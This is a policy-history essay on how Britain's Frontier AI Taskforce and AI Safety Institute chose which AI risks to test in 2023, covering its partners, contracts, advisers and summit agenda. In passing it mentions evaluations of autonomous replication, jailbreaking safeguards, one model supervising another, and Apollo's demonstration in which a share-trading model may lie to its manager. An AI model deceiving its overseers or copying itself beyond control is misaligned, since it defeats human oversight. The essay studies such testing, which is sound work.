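# How outside evaluators shaped which AI risks governments tested in 2023

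## What governments could test in 2023, and three explanations of what they chose

In 2023 several governments set out to test the most capable AI models themselves. Until then, most of this testing had taken place inside the companies that built the models. Hardly any officials had the training to repeat it, so governments contracted non-profits and security firms, took specialists on secondment, and recruited others from universities and AI companies.

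Britain is the clearest case, because its taskforce hired evaluators and showed results within the year. Much of its work concerned biological misuse, cyber attacks and AI systems that act without human control. It gave less attention to bias, discrimination and other harms from AI systems already in use. Several of the evaluators came from the AI safety community, a network of researchers and non-profits who work mainly on catastrophic harm from advanced AI. People still disagree about whether these evaluators led the government to focus on these risks or it would have made much the same choice anyway.

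### What an evaluation is

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. It consists of a task, a score, and a comparison that gives the score some meaning. A simple example comes from the AI Safety Institute's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, a set of results from May 2024. (The AI Safety Institute, or AISI, is the British body that succeeded the taskforce; since February 2025 its name has been the AI Security Institute.)

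The task was a type of security puzzle known as "capture the flag". The model had to find a string of text hidden in a file, which required other work first, such as writing a script or sending queries to a server. The testers gave each model a command line, a file editor and three attempts per puzzle. They counted a puzzle as solved if any attempt succeeded, and each model's score was the share of puzzles it solved. Of the 95 puzzles, 83 were for high-school students and 12 for university students, which gave the testers a human level for comparison. The best models solved more than half of the high-school puzzles. On the university puzzles, they could sometimes take a file apart to see how it worked, but they made no progress on the other kinds of problem. All 95 puzzles were public, so the solutions might have been in the models' training data. The testers therefore wrote ten new puzzles,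 and the models did about as well on those.

A minister would learn little from the result "more than half" without knowing that it refers to puzzles for schoolchildren. Even with that context, the result is modest evidence about real attacks because, as AISI warned, puzzles designed for teaching may miss the parts of cyber security that matter most.

This format doesn't favour one risk over another, and whoever chooses the task decides which risk is tested. For example, to test for bias, an evaluator could ask a model to advise a teenager on a career, measure how often it recommends a well-paid one, and compare the result with that for an otherwise identical teenager with poorer parents.

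Some evaluations are much harder to run than a set of puzzles. The AI Safety Institute (2024) described four techniques:

- automated question sets, which it called broad but shallow;
- red-teaming, in which experts spend time with a model trying to draw out harmful abilities and break its safeguards;
- human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps a person with a harmful task beyond what existing tools such as web search already offer;
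- agent evaluations, in which the model plans and uses tools with little supervision.

An official with a laptop could run a ready-made question set, but an uplift study in biology needs biologists, human participants and someone who knows which questions are dangerous.

### What "frontier AI" meant

The British government wanted to test "frontier AI", a term it adopted in 2023. Its guidance for the summit it hosted that November, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. At the time this mainly meant the models underlying the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Bard, which the government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* gave as examples.

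*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) had already defined the term differently, reserving it for capable general models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Its examples of such abilities were helping a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, producing highly persuasive personalised disinformation, mounting catastrophic cyber attacks and evading human control.

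The two definitions covered much the same models in 2023, but they lead testers in different directions. Under the British definition, a chatbot is frontier AI because it is powerful, and testers may examine it for anything, including bias. Anderljung and colleagues made danger part of the definition, so testers already know what to look for, though they also wrote that the risks of current systems needed urgent attention. In practice, the British guidance ended up close to this narrower reading because it limited the summit to risks from the most dangerous capabilities.

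### Two research communities and their tests

Two groups of researchers had ideas about what to test, but they had little to do with each other. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), both fields became established from the mid-2010s, as organisations began using AI systems. AI ethics researchers work on bias, discrimination, labour, privacy and accountability in those systems. They met at new conferences such as FAccT (Fairness, Accountability and Transparency) and centred their work on the experience of affected communities.

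The AI safety community began with alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* traces the community's ideas to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and to the study of existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term future. The community grew through career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Its members work in AI companies, universities and policy organisations. Researchers at Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, argue that working in all these places ensures the community a continuing voice in debates about AI.

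*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within either the AI safety or the AI ethics community. Co-authoring a paper differs from recommending a colleague for a government job, but it is reasonable to suspect that a taskforce that began hiring in one community would have had to make a separate effort to reach the other.

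Their tests were also at very different stages. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) noted that existing evaluations measured gender and racial bias, toxicity (abusive or offensive output), truthfulness and the reproduction of copyrighted text. Very few deliberately targeted extreme risks, which the paper defined as harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars.

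For those risks there were only early trials. Before the wider release of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, ARC Evals, a team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, had tested them for autonomous replication, the ability of a model to copy itself, obtain resources and keep running without human help. OpenAI and its outside testers had tried GPT-4 on cyber operations and on buying certain chemicals. To measure manipulation, Google DeepMind was developing a game in which a model must get an unsuspecting person to say a chosen word. Shevlane and colleagues had a stake in this field. They wanted more such tests, many worked for the companies and non-profits involved, and at least four later advised or joined the British taskforce.

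If governments had simply used the tests that existed in early 2023, they would have started with bias, which complicates any claim that the available tools determined their choice. But much of what AI ethics researchers study does not fit into a model test. Shevlane and colleagues excluded "structural" risks because these depend heavily on the society around the model, so testing the model alone reveals less about them. AI's effect on working conditions is presumably one such risk. A bias benchmark therefore covered only part of the ethics agenda, while a test for autonomous replication addressed a central concern of the safety community.

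### One researcher and £100 million

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of the taskforce in June 2023. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which housed it, had roughly 1,500 civil servants, and only one was a frontier AI researcher, according to Hogarth in the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023). That researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had three years' experience and had paused a PhD in April to join. The count excludes the intelligence agencies and the rest of government, where others may have understood these models, but the department responsible for testing them could have done very little alone.

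The Frontier AI Taskforce had £100 million to spend, but Hogarth wrote in its second progress report (2023) that persuading leading researchers to join was the hardest challenge, because government could not match what AI companies paid. He tracked progress by adding up his researchers' years of experience in frontier AI, which rose from three in June to 50 after eleven weeks and 150 by the end of October. This is a crude measure of state capacity, and it favours one kind of expertise, since someone who had spent twenty years auditing welfare systems for discrimination would probably have added nothing to the total.

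Testing capacity also depended on access and equipment. Only the companies could open their unreleased models to outsiders, and the UK government relied on their promises to do so. The supercomputer officials hoped to use for larger experiments did not exist yet. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) acknowledged that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the leading companies and that no government could verify the results.

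The United States was in a slightly better position. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, already ran a test of face recognition systems. But Anthropic estimated that about 22 more posts would double the agency's AI staff. The estimate comes from a document in which the company lobbied for a larger NIST budget, so it is only a rough guide to the size of that staff.

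The British effort went from announcement to published scores in a little over a year:

- **March and April 2023.** Ministers announce a Foundation Model Taskforce and, on 24 April, its £100 million. In the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* the emphasis is on national capability, better public services and wide adoption, with safety and reliability alongside.
- **18 June 2023.** The government names Hogarth as chair. Safety research is now "a key focus", according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, and AI companies have promised early or priority access to their models.
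- **7 September 2023.** The taskforce becomes the Frontier AI Taskforce and announces an advisory board and its first partner organisations.
- **30 October 2023.** Hogarth reports 11 partners and promises summit demonstrations on misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress.
- **1 and 2 November 2023.** Britain hosts the summit at Bletchley Park and launches AISI as the taskforce's successor.
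- **February 2024.** Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, reports that tests of unreleased models have begun and that the number of partners has passed 20. Four days later AISI publishes summaries of its summit demonstrations, a study of bias among them.
- **20 May 2024.** AISI publishes its first technical results, for five models that it does not name. By then it has more than 30 technical researchers, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024).

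### Three explanations

The puzzle is why bias received less emphasis than other risks, since nobody removed it from the list. In November 2023 the government gave AISI four priorities for evaluation: abilities that could help malicious actors, societal impacts (including biased outputs and systemic discrimination), the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. AISI's May 2024 results covered cyber attack, chemistry and biology, autonomous action and safeguards, but not societal impacts.

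One explanation is that the supply of expertise decided what governments tested. A department with one researcher can test only what its partners know how to test. AISI came close to admitting this in February 2024, when it wrote that its first scope covered serious risks for which it had the skills in-house or could find a partner who did. If this explanation is right, the British tests should follow methods the partners already had, and governments that relied on other experts should have tested other things. A match between the tests and the partners' earlier work is weak evidence on its own, because a minister who had already chosen to test for cyber attack would naturally hire a cyber security firm, and the tests would still resemble that firm's earlier work. Comparing Britain with the United States and Singapore is more useful, although those countries differ from Britain in their politics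 as well as in their choice of experts.

Ministers may instead have chosen which risks to test. If so, the scope should predate the contracts. The June 2023 announcement seems to support this explanation, because it put safety research first nearly three months before the taskforce named its first partners. But "safety" is a broad term, and the explanation depends on whether ministers already had the particular risks in mind. Even if they did, that would show only that the contractors did not set the scope. Ministers take advice, and their advisers may have belonged to the same community as the contractors.

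The third explanation is that the taskforce filled a gap in state capacity. It took on the risks that no other part of the state could test, and left alone those that were already being handled elsewhere. Ministers made both arguments in 2023. They wrote that only governments could run evaluations that touch on national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge, and that bias, misinformation and job losses were best left to international and domestic processes already under way. But a process can produce a white paper that discusses bias without giving any public body the ability to test a chatbot for it. If no other public body had the staff and model access to do that in 2023, then bias was also a gap, and this explanation cannot account for why the taskforce gave it less attention.

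All three explanations can be true. Ministers may have chosen the heading "misuse", a look at what other departments were doing may have narrowed it to biology and cyber attack, and a contractor's existing method may have determined what the model had to do. AISI's own account does not settle how much each contributed, or at which step, because the same February 2024 paper explained its scope both by the partners it could find and by where it could "add most value". The order of events and the choices of other governments are better evidence than an institution's later explanation of its own decisions.

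## How ministers turned to extreme risks before the evaluators were hired

British ministers were worried about extreme risks before the evaluators arrived, which suggests that the evaluators did not persuade them to worry. Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, discussed existential threats with AI executives in May 2023, fifteen weeks before the taskforce named its first partners. But other people could have brought him the idea, including advisers who shared the evaluators' outlook, so it matters who was talking to ministers and when.

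### The first plan for the £100 million

Ministers announced the taskforce's funding on 24 April 2023 and planned to spend it on infrastructure for foundation models (general-purpose models trained on broad data) and on buying AI for public services. They expected the first public service pilots within six months. The UK government cited research suggesting that wide adoption could triple national productivity growth, and gave faster diagnoses, drug discovery and more free time for teachers as examples of the benefits.

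Safety was part of this plan. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, said the taskforce would prioritise safe and reliable models so that the public and businesses would trust them enough to use them. A hospital chatbot that invents drug doses is unsafe in this sense. Ministers did not mention weapons, cyber attacks or loss of control.

Their policy on regulation was similarly relaxed. A white paper in March had proposed light rules, applied by existing regulators, partly to attract AI companies to Britain. But over the next two months, more than 1,000 researchers and technologists called for a six-month pause in AI development, and the government began telling journalists that it would take a harder line, according to *Is the government's approach to AI hardening?* (Hayward, 2023).

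### The May meeting and the extinction statement

On 24 May Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street, and a joint statement appeared the same day. According to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The executives agreed to work with the taskforce, which was still meant to improve public services but now also had to advance approaches to AI safety that could inform other countries.

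A year and a half later, TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gave a fuller account, based on two people with knowledge of the meeting. They said that after a polite discussion of economic opportunities, Sunak surprised his visitors by turning to the risks. He asked why they had signed a declaration that AI was as risky as pandemics or nuclear war.

This description fits a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI. The statement, which all three executives signed, called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". But the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) is dated 30 May, six days after the meeting. Sunak confirmed this order in STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at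 risk of extinction posed by AI*, where he responded to the published statement by saying that he had met the executives "last week".

The Center for AI Safety did not give the date of each signature, so the three may already have signed in private and Sunak may have seen the text early. Or TIME's sources, looking back, may have merged the meeting with the news that followed it. If Sunak did have an advance copy, someone was passing a safety group's unpublished work to the Prime Minister in May, which TIME did not report.

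The joint statement is firmer evidence than these recollections. It shows that existential threats came up at the 24 May meeting, but not who had drawn Sunak's attention to them. It may have been Hassabis. The New Statesman (2026) reported that he briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat, but gave no month, so the briefing may have come before or after the meeting.

### From the June speech to the summit's agenda

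On 12 June, Sunak (2023) made the new emphasis public in his *PM London Tech Week speech*, telling technology companies that the pioneers of AI were warning of dangers up to "the most extreme risks of all". He announced a global summit on AI safety and said that the three companies would give Britain early or priority access to their models, though officials had yet to work out what that access would involve in practice.

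In April the £100 million had been for infrastructure and procurement, but Sunak now presented it as funding for AI safety and said it was more than any other government had committed. Using AI in public services remained a separate aim of his strategy.

Sunak had a political reason for this change that did not depend on any evaluator. He wanted Britain to be the home of global AI safety regulation. Several international bodies were already discussing AI, including bias, but none had held a summit on its most extreme risks. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, a comment for the think tank Institute for Government, Matthew Gill wrote that the Prime Minister deserved credit for attempting global leadership on AI, despite criticism of the summit's "doom-laden" focus. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who was one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, later told MPs that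 in the summer the organisers would probably have been happy if their main result was putting AI safety on the international agenda.

In June, though, Sunak had not settled on particular risks. Asked at the same event whether AI posed an existential risk, he gave an answer so broad that a taskforce could have based almost any programme of tests on it. The Independent's *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation* reported that he began with jobs and misuse. He then mentioned "capability overhang", meaning that a model may be able to do things its creators did not foresee, and only after that the risks that "some would call existential".

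Six days later ministers appointed Ian Hogarth as chair. In an essay for the *Financial Times* magazine earlier that year, he had called for a slowdown in the race to "God-like AI" and written that it would probably take a catastrophe caused by misuse to wake up governments, according to The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers*. Ministers would have been unlikely to choose him if they had wanted a taskforce mainly for hospital chatbots, so his appointment is good evidence that they were focusing on extreme risks by June. It also put someone with strong views on those risks in charge of choosing the partners.

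The list of risks became more specific in September. On 4 September the UK government announced that the summit would focus on dangerous capabilities of the most powerful systems, such as making information that could undermine biosecurity more widely accessible. Three days later the Foundation Model Taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce, a change Hogarth justified by citing "potentially significant frontier risks". The taskforce said that a model approaching human ability at writing software could increase cyber threats, and that one better at modelling biology could increase biological threats.

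The new name also covered a narrower range of models. "Foundation model" describes how developers build a model, so the old name included older and weaker models that people were already using. A model counts as "frontier" only until better ones appear, though it can still do harm after that, for example through bias. In July, Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, had called "frontier model" an undefinable, moving target that left existing models out of governance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. He was writing about the term in general, but his point also applies to the taskforce.

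In their guidance for the summit, ministers left out much of what they counted as AI safety. The UK government first defined AI safety as preventing and reducing physical, psychological or economic harms from AI, whether to one person or the whole world. This definition easily covers bias. The government then chose two categories of risk for the summit: misuse, such as help with biological or cyber attacks, and loss of control over advanced systems. In a late October press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, officials gave other harms a smaller role by adding discussions of election disruption, bias, crime and online safety.

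Clifford explained this focus to MPs on 8 November, a week after the summit (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). He said OpenAI had reportedly spent about $60 million on training GPT-4, and he expected companies to release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much. More investment generally produced more capable models, he said, but nobody could predict what a particular model would be able to do. He added that companies would by default make these models widely available, including to people who wished Britain harm.

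This reasoning leads naturally to tests for dangerous new abilities, and a minister could follow it without having heard of any particular evaluation. It doesn't exclude bias, which Clifford told the committee was also a safety risk. He said the summit had covered bias in its sessions on how AI would affect society. Clifford helped organise the summit and gave this account afterwards, so he may have made the reasoning sound clearer than it was in the June discussions.

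### The October discussion paper

On 25 October, a week before the summit, the government published a long discussion paper on what frontier models could do and what might go wrong. In the UK government's *Frontier AI*, officials sorted the risks into three areas:

- **Societal harms:** false or unreliable information, disruption to jobs, and bias.
- **Misuse:** help with biological or chemical weapons, cyber attacks and disinformation campaigns.
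- **Loss of control:** people hand over decisions to AI systems until they can no longer easily take them back, or the systems themselves act to gain influence.

The officials were most doubtful about loss of control, which they called "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". They wrote that a system could take control from people only if it tended to act that way and could overcome countermeasures. They said no existing system could survive, copy itself and adapt on its own, although AI agents could do some of the relevant tasks. Many experts thought the danger very unlikely, and some thought that attention to it distracted from present harms. Many others considered a permanent and catastrophic loss of control a real possibility.

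The officials were also cautious about misuse. Studies had not yet compared AI models with tools such as web search, so it was unclear whether the models gave would-be biological attackers any extra help. In cyber security, the models were of limited help to attackers because they often invented facts or gave useless answers. The officials expected misuse to become a bigger problem in both fields.

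The officials wrote about bias with more confidence. Models learn stereotypes from their training text, and removing race and gender from the data generally fails to prevent this, because a model can infer them from names and locations. They warned of profound consequences in recruitment, lending and healthcare.

By its own account, the government had better evidence for bias than for the risks it had chosen to emphasise. A government may still reasonably spend more on an uncertain disaster than on a well-documented smaller harm, especially if models are improving quickly. Sunak (2023) made roughly this case the next day in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*. He said that nobody needed to lose sleep over losing control of AI and that some experts thought it would never happen, but that the consequences would be incredibly serious if it did. He also promised that the new AI Safety Institute would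 examine everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks.

Eight experts with differing views on AI reviewed the paper. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who had signed the extinction statement, and Paul Christiano, who co-founded the Alignment Research Center, were already advising the taskforce. The other reviewers were Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and well-known sceptic of exaggerated claims about AI; Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher; Irene Solaiman, who studies the social impact of AI models; William Isaac; Alexander Babuta; and John McDermid.

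This panel is evidence against the claim that ministers heard only from the safety community, but its members had little power over the choice of risks. Officials stressed that the reviewers "only provided comments" and that the paper was not government policy. Ministers had announced the summit's focus on dangerous capabilities seven weeks before the paper appeared. The reviewers may have made the paper more cautious, but officials did not publish the comments, so the reviewers' effect on the text is unknown.

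### Whether the evaluators could have come first

The taskforce's first partnerships date from 7 September, and it announced more in October. Sunak had turned his attention to extreme risks months earlier. The contractors can't have first prompted that change unless they were advising ministers informally by May, and no published account shows that they were.

We can conclude less from the dates about how the particular risks were chosen. Officials gave biosecurity as their example only three days before the taskforce announced its partners, and they must already have been talking to those partners. By the same date the taskforce had also recruited researchers with experience at Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, all of which work on AI safety. These recruits and partners may well have helped turn "the most extreme risks" into a list of biology,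 cyber attack and autonomy.

Before Sunak met the heads of three AI companies in May, ARC Evals, which later became a partner of the taskforce, had tested models from two of them. The heads of those two could have told him what the tests involved, but neither the joint statement nor TIME's account mentions this.

### The advisers closest to ministers

Two people with knowledge of frontier AI were close to ministers before Hogarth arrived. Clifford was advising Sunak and Donelan on the taskforce's development by 24 April. Donelan had also recruited Rajkumar, her department's only frontier AI researcher. Hogarth, who worked with him, later wrote that Rajkumar had "materially influenced" many of Britain's efforts on frontier AI safety. This is unusually direct evidence of an adviser's influence, but it doesn't show which risks Rajkumar favoured, or whether ministers would have chosen differently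 without him.

Reporters looked specifically for links to effective altruism. *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*, an investigation by the journalism non-profit The Citizens published in Byline Times, documented that Christiano had publicly supported the movement and noted that his Alignment Research Center was one of the government's partners. It also documented that David Krueger, a Cambridge researcher helping to plan the taskforce's work, had mentored people for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation linked to the movement.

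The Citizens inferred from these ties that the group might neglect present harms. That suspicion is reasonable, since people tend to recommend the problems they have spent years on. But the reporters did not identify any meeting, draft or advice through which either man changed the government's list of risks. The timing also weakens their argument, because the taskforce announced both men's roles on 7 September, months after Sunak's June speech. Clifford had been there since April, but Byline Times did not describe him as an effective altruist.

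Meanwhile, advisers on present harms were losing their formal positions. The terms of the AI Council, an expert body advising the UK government, were ending, and the government said a wider group of advisers would complement the new taskforce. Around August, officials told the eight-member advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) that the board would close. The centre worked on how public bodies used algorithms, which were already helping to predict welfare fraud. Neil Lawrence, the board's interim chair, told The Record that Hogarth's concern with superhuman AI was a misleading framing, because the practical question was what to do now about regulation and governance.

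The Record reported that the advisory board closed as the taskforce grew, but did not show that one caused the other. The department said that the members had served fixed terms and that it was now consulting a broader group. A former senior official said that ministers were already no longer invested in the centre's work by the time it had reached its fourth prime minister and seventh secretary of state. On that account, the advisers who knew most about bias in public services had lost their influence before Hogarth was appointed, and ministers had less reason to listen to their objections when the government turned to extreme risks.

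Sunak's own statements are the clearest evidence of outside influence. In June he cited the warnings of AI's pioneers to explain his interest in safety. In October he quoted the extinction statement and said that when so many of the biggest developers warned of such risks, leaders had a responsibility to act. So the idea reached him at least partly through the public warnings of company heads and prominent scientists. Some of those warnings came from the same community as the evaluators. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement in May, was among the taskforce's first partners in September.

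## Whom the British taskforce brought in, and how their skills set its scope

By the end of October 2023 the taskforce had 11 partner organisations. Only four came from the AI safety community, but eight worked on misuse, safeguards or loss of control, and one worked on social harm.

The taskforce's recruits, secondees and advisers probably had more say over its plans than most of the partners did, because some of them helped write those plans.

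### The 11 partners

The Frontier AI Taskforce named six partners on 7 September. In October it added Faculty, Advai and Gryphon Scientific to study how AI could improve people's abilities in specialised fields and how well current safeguards worked, according to SystemTek's *Frontier AI Taskforce brings in leading technical organisations to research risks* (2023). The last two partners, Apollo Research and OpenMined, joined on 30 October.

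| Main risk | Partner | Type of organisation | Work for the taskforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | ARC Evals | AI safety non-profit | Assess risks "just beyond the frontier" |
| Loss of control | Redwood Research | AI safety non-profit | Study how well one AI model can supervise another |
| Loss of control | Apollo Research | AI safety organisation | Study deceptive behaviour in models |
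| Biological misuse | Gryphon Scientific | Life sciences consultancy | Study language models as a tool in the life sciences |
| Biological misuse (probably) | RAND | Policy research non-profit | Work with ARC Evals on risks beyond the frontier |
| Cyber attack | Trail of Bits | Security firm | Build tests of cyber abilities |
| Misuse and safeguards | Faculty | AI company | Measure how much models help a novice do harm |
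| Safeguards | Advai | AI testing firm | Find weaknesses in AI systems |
| Social harm | Collective Intelligence Project | Governance non-profit | Develop social evaluations |
| No single risk | Center for AI Safety | AI safety non-profit | Connect the taskforce with other scientists |
| No single risk | OpenMined | Software non-profit | Build infrastructure for research access |

The taskforce did not say which risk RAND would examine, but one of the two researchers it named, Christopher Mouton, was studying whether AI models could help plan a biological attack. Faculty and Advai were commercial suppliers. CFOtech UK reported that Faculty had worked for the government for nearly a decade, including on an early warning system for COVID-19.

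The taskforce's four partners from the AI safety community were ARC Evals, Redwood Research, Apollo Research and the Center for AI Safety. A looser definition of that community, covering any non-profit that studied catastrophic risks from AI, would add RAND. The community was strongest on loss of control, where it supplied all three partners. It supplied none on cyber attack, for which the taskforce used a commercial security firm.

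On the web page for the Frontier AI Taskforce's October report, officials described the network as having expertise "across biosecurity, cybersecurity and deceptive behaviour". They did not mention social harm, although the Collective Intelligence Project had been a partner since September.

### What the department paid for

The department published contracts with four of the partners in 2023, and none of the four belongs to the AI safety community. The earliest contract paid Trail of Bits £164,700 for four weeks' work on tests of cyber abilities, according to the government procurement register Contracts Finder (2023). The work began on 24 July, more than six weeks before the taskforce announced the partnership.

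Officials had therefore chosen cyber attack as a subject by late July, after Sunak's June speech on extreme risks but before the government announced that the summit would focus on dangerous capabilities. The contract does not show whether a minister, Hogarth or the firm suggested it.

Contracts Finder shows that Trail of Bits received another £88,000 for two weeks in September. The firm then received £406,100 for a longer phase, which officials titled *Impact Assessment of Global Proliferation of AI Cyber Capabilities on National Security* (Find Tender, 2023). Heidy Khlaaf, who had earlier led the safety evaluation of Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code, led the firm's work for the taskforce. She later criticised the field's focus on catastrophic risks.

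Faculty's contract was worth £487,325, according to Find Tender's *AI Safety Research Services* (2023). The department paid Advai £122,870 and Gryphon Scientific £52,776 under contracts listed on Contracts Finder. The six contracts total about £1.3 million, half of which went to Trail of Bits. That total is a little over 1% of the taskforce's £100 million. The other partners may also have been paid, through grants or small purchases.

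The wording of some contracts suggests that suppliers' skills shaped the work. The department described Advai's task as research into AI safety "regarding a unique capability Advai have", without naming a risk. It used nearly the same phrase for Faculty. It chose both suppliers without a competition, and for Faculty it justified this by stating that no other firm could provide the service.

Officials' description of a supplier as unique is weaker evidence than it seems. British procurement rules let a department skip a competition when only one supplier can do the job, and the summit was less than two months away, so officials had a reason to call a supplier unique. They had also specified the subject for Trail of Bits (cyber abilities) and Gryphon Scientific (the life sciences). On paper, then, the supplier's skill defined the work only in the other two cases.

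The contracts' deadlines probably mattered more than their wording. None of the 2023 contracts with a published end date ran longer than two months, and a firm with eight weeks to deliver will mostly use methods it already has.

Early in 2024, after the taskforce had become AISI, the department signed a larger round of contracts worth about £2.4 million, including later extensions:

- Faculty received £1,054,475 for work on jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards), biological data and targeted phishing emails, according to Contracts Finder (2024).
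- Gryphon Scientific's work, which the department described only as analysis and research for AISI's programmes, came to about £392,000, as Contracts Finder shows.
- Trail of Bits received £255,600 to evaluate safeguards, according to Find Tender's *AI Safety Guardrails Evaluation* (2024).
- FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, received £235,084 for biology tests in which the model can use tools, as Find a Tender (2024) records.
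- Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to effective altruism, received about £233,000 to write evaluation tasks, according to Contracts Finder.
- Gray Swan AI received £128,770 for work on safeguards and on measuring offensive cyber abilities, as Contracts Finder shows.
- Turing Innovations received about £107,000 for red-teaming with human experts, according to Contracts Finder.

None of these descriptions mentions bias or any other social harm, though a few are too vague to rule it out.

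The department later began to specify studies before looking for suppliers. In Find Tender's *Human Uplift Studies*, it invited bids for a laboratory study of whether language models make synthetic biology accessible to non-experts. Officials could by then write the research question themselves, which few could have done in July 2023.

AISI still bought many of its tests. In October 2024 the department signed a £2.3 million contract to run a fund for outside evaluations of dangerous capabilities, because AISI wanted to "massively increase" the number it had, according to Contracts Finder (2025). In July 2025 the department published a contract for a partner on cyber and autonomous capabilities (Find Tender, *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*, 2025). Stotles' page of the same title lists Rethink Priorities' British arm as the supplier and the value as £5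 million.

### Recruits and secondments

A research director, unlike a contractor, helps to choose the research questions. Among the taskforce's recruits, David Krueger, who led a research group at Cambridge on deep learning and AI alignment, had the clearest role of this kind. The taskforce announced that he would work with it "as it scopes its research programme" before the summit. This is the most direct evidence that a member of the AI safety community helped to plan the tests, though it does not show what he recommended or whether anyone disagreed.

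Yarin Gal, a machine learning researcher, became research director while keeping his post at Oxford. Jade Leung came from OpenAI, where she had worked on the governance of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. The specialists in social harm were Rumman Chowdhury, who joined in October, and the two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, who came on secondment.

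In February 2024 Hogarth announced that Krueger was returning to academia and advocacy, and that Chowdhury would collaborate with AISI in other ways. Geoffrey Irving, who had led an alignment team at Google DeepMind, and Chris Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist at Oxford, joined Gal as research directors. Summerfield took charge of work on societal impacts, so one of the three research directors focused on that subject, a larger share than among the partners.

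### The advisory board

The taskforce had announced a seven-member advisory board in September. Three of the members were national security officials:

- Anne Keast-Butler, director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency;
- Matt Collins, deputy national security adviser;
- Alex van Someren, chief scientific adviser for national security.

The other four were Yoshua Bengio, Paul Christiano, Matt Clifford as vice-chair, and Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges.

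Christiano clearly belongs to the AI safety community. Bengio became known for deep learning and only later turned to extreme risks, so the community had one or two seats on the board, depending on whether he counts. National security specialists had more than two. Nobody on the board specialised in bias, discrimination or labour. Stokes-Lampard came closest to representing people already affected by AI, as the taskforce chose her partly because she could see how chatbots were affecting diagnosis.

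The taskforce said it wanted security expertise on the board because several frontier risks touched on national security, which suggests that it picked the risks before the members. Security officials may therefore not have introduced cyber attacks and biological weapons as subjects, though they would have had their own reasons to care about them even if nobody from the AI safety community had advised the government.

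Christiano had a closer link to the testing because ARC Evals, one of the taskforce's first partners, was still part of his Alignment Research Center, though it was planning to become independent. The taskforce said all appointments would follow the department's normal policy on conflicts of interest.

### From a partner's proposal to the summit

Apollo Research is the clearest example of how a partner's idea could become a government demonstration. In *The UK AI Safety Summit*, published before the summit, Apollo wrote that it had proposed several activities to the taskforce "a while back". One was to have evaluators demonstrate their methods to the delegates. The extreme risks Apollo thought delegates should understand were strategic deception, biological risks, and weaknesses in the security of AI systems, including ways round their safeguards.

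On 11 October, Apollo Research argued in *Recommendations For The Next Stages Of The Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023) that the taskforce should focus on national security and systemic risk, and might eventually become a regulator that could license AI companies. The taskforce named Apollo as a partner on 30 October. On 1 November the government opened its summit with demonstrations by evaluators, including Apollo's test of strategic deception.

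Apollo, a supplier, recommended a subject, had a method for testing it, and then saw the government present the result. But the government had announced the summit's focus on dangerous capabilities five weeks before Apollo's October advice, so that advice can't have been the source of the focus. One of the taskforce's four demonstration areas, societal harm, was also not on Apollo's list of extreme risks. Apollo most plausibly added a specific test for "loss of control", a term that could have meant many things to a minister. In the test, a model trades shares and may lie to its manager.

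Several partners contributed work for the summit, according to the AI Safety Institute. Trail of Bits divided a cyber attack into separate tasks, and Faculty tried to get around safeguards. All three partners on loss of control also contributed. ARC Evals (later renamed METR) provided work it had already partly published, Apollo provided its trading test, and Redwood Research provided a test of one model supervising another.

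Government researchers themselves tested a series of models on 101 microbiology questions and ran the study of bias, which included a new test of career advice. Unlike the demonstrations of loss of control, the bias study therefore did not depend on finding an outside partner.

### The criterion of February 2024

On 9 February 2024 the AI Safety Institute said it had chosen its first agenda to cover areas where risks were "both significant and plausible", and where it had been able to establish "in-house capability or partner with those that have it".

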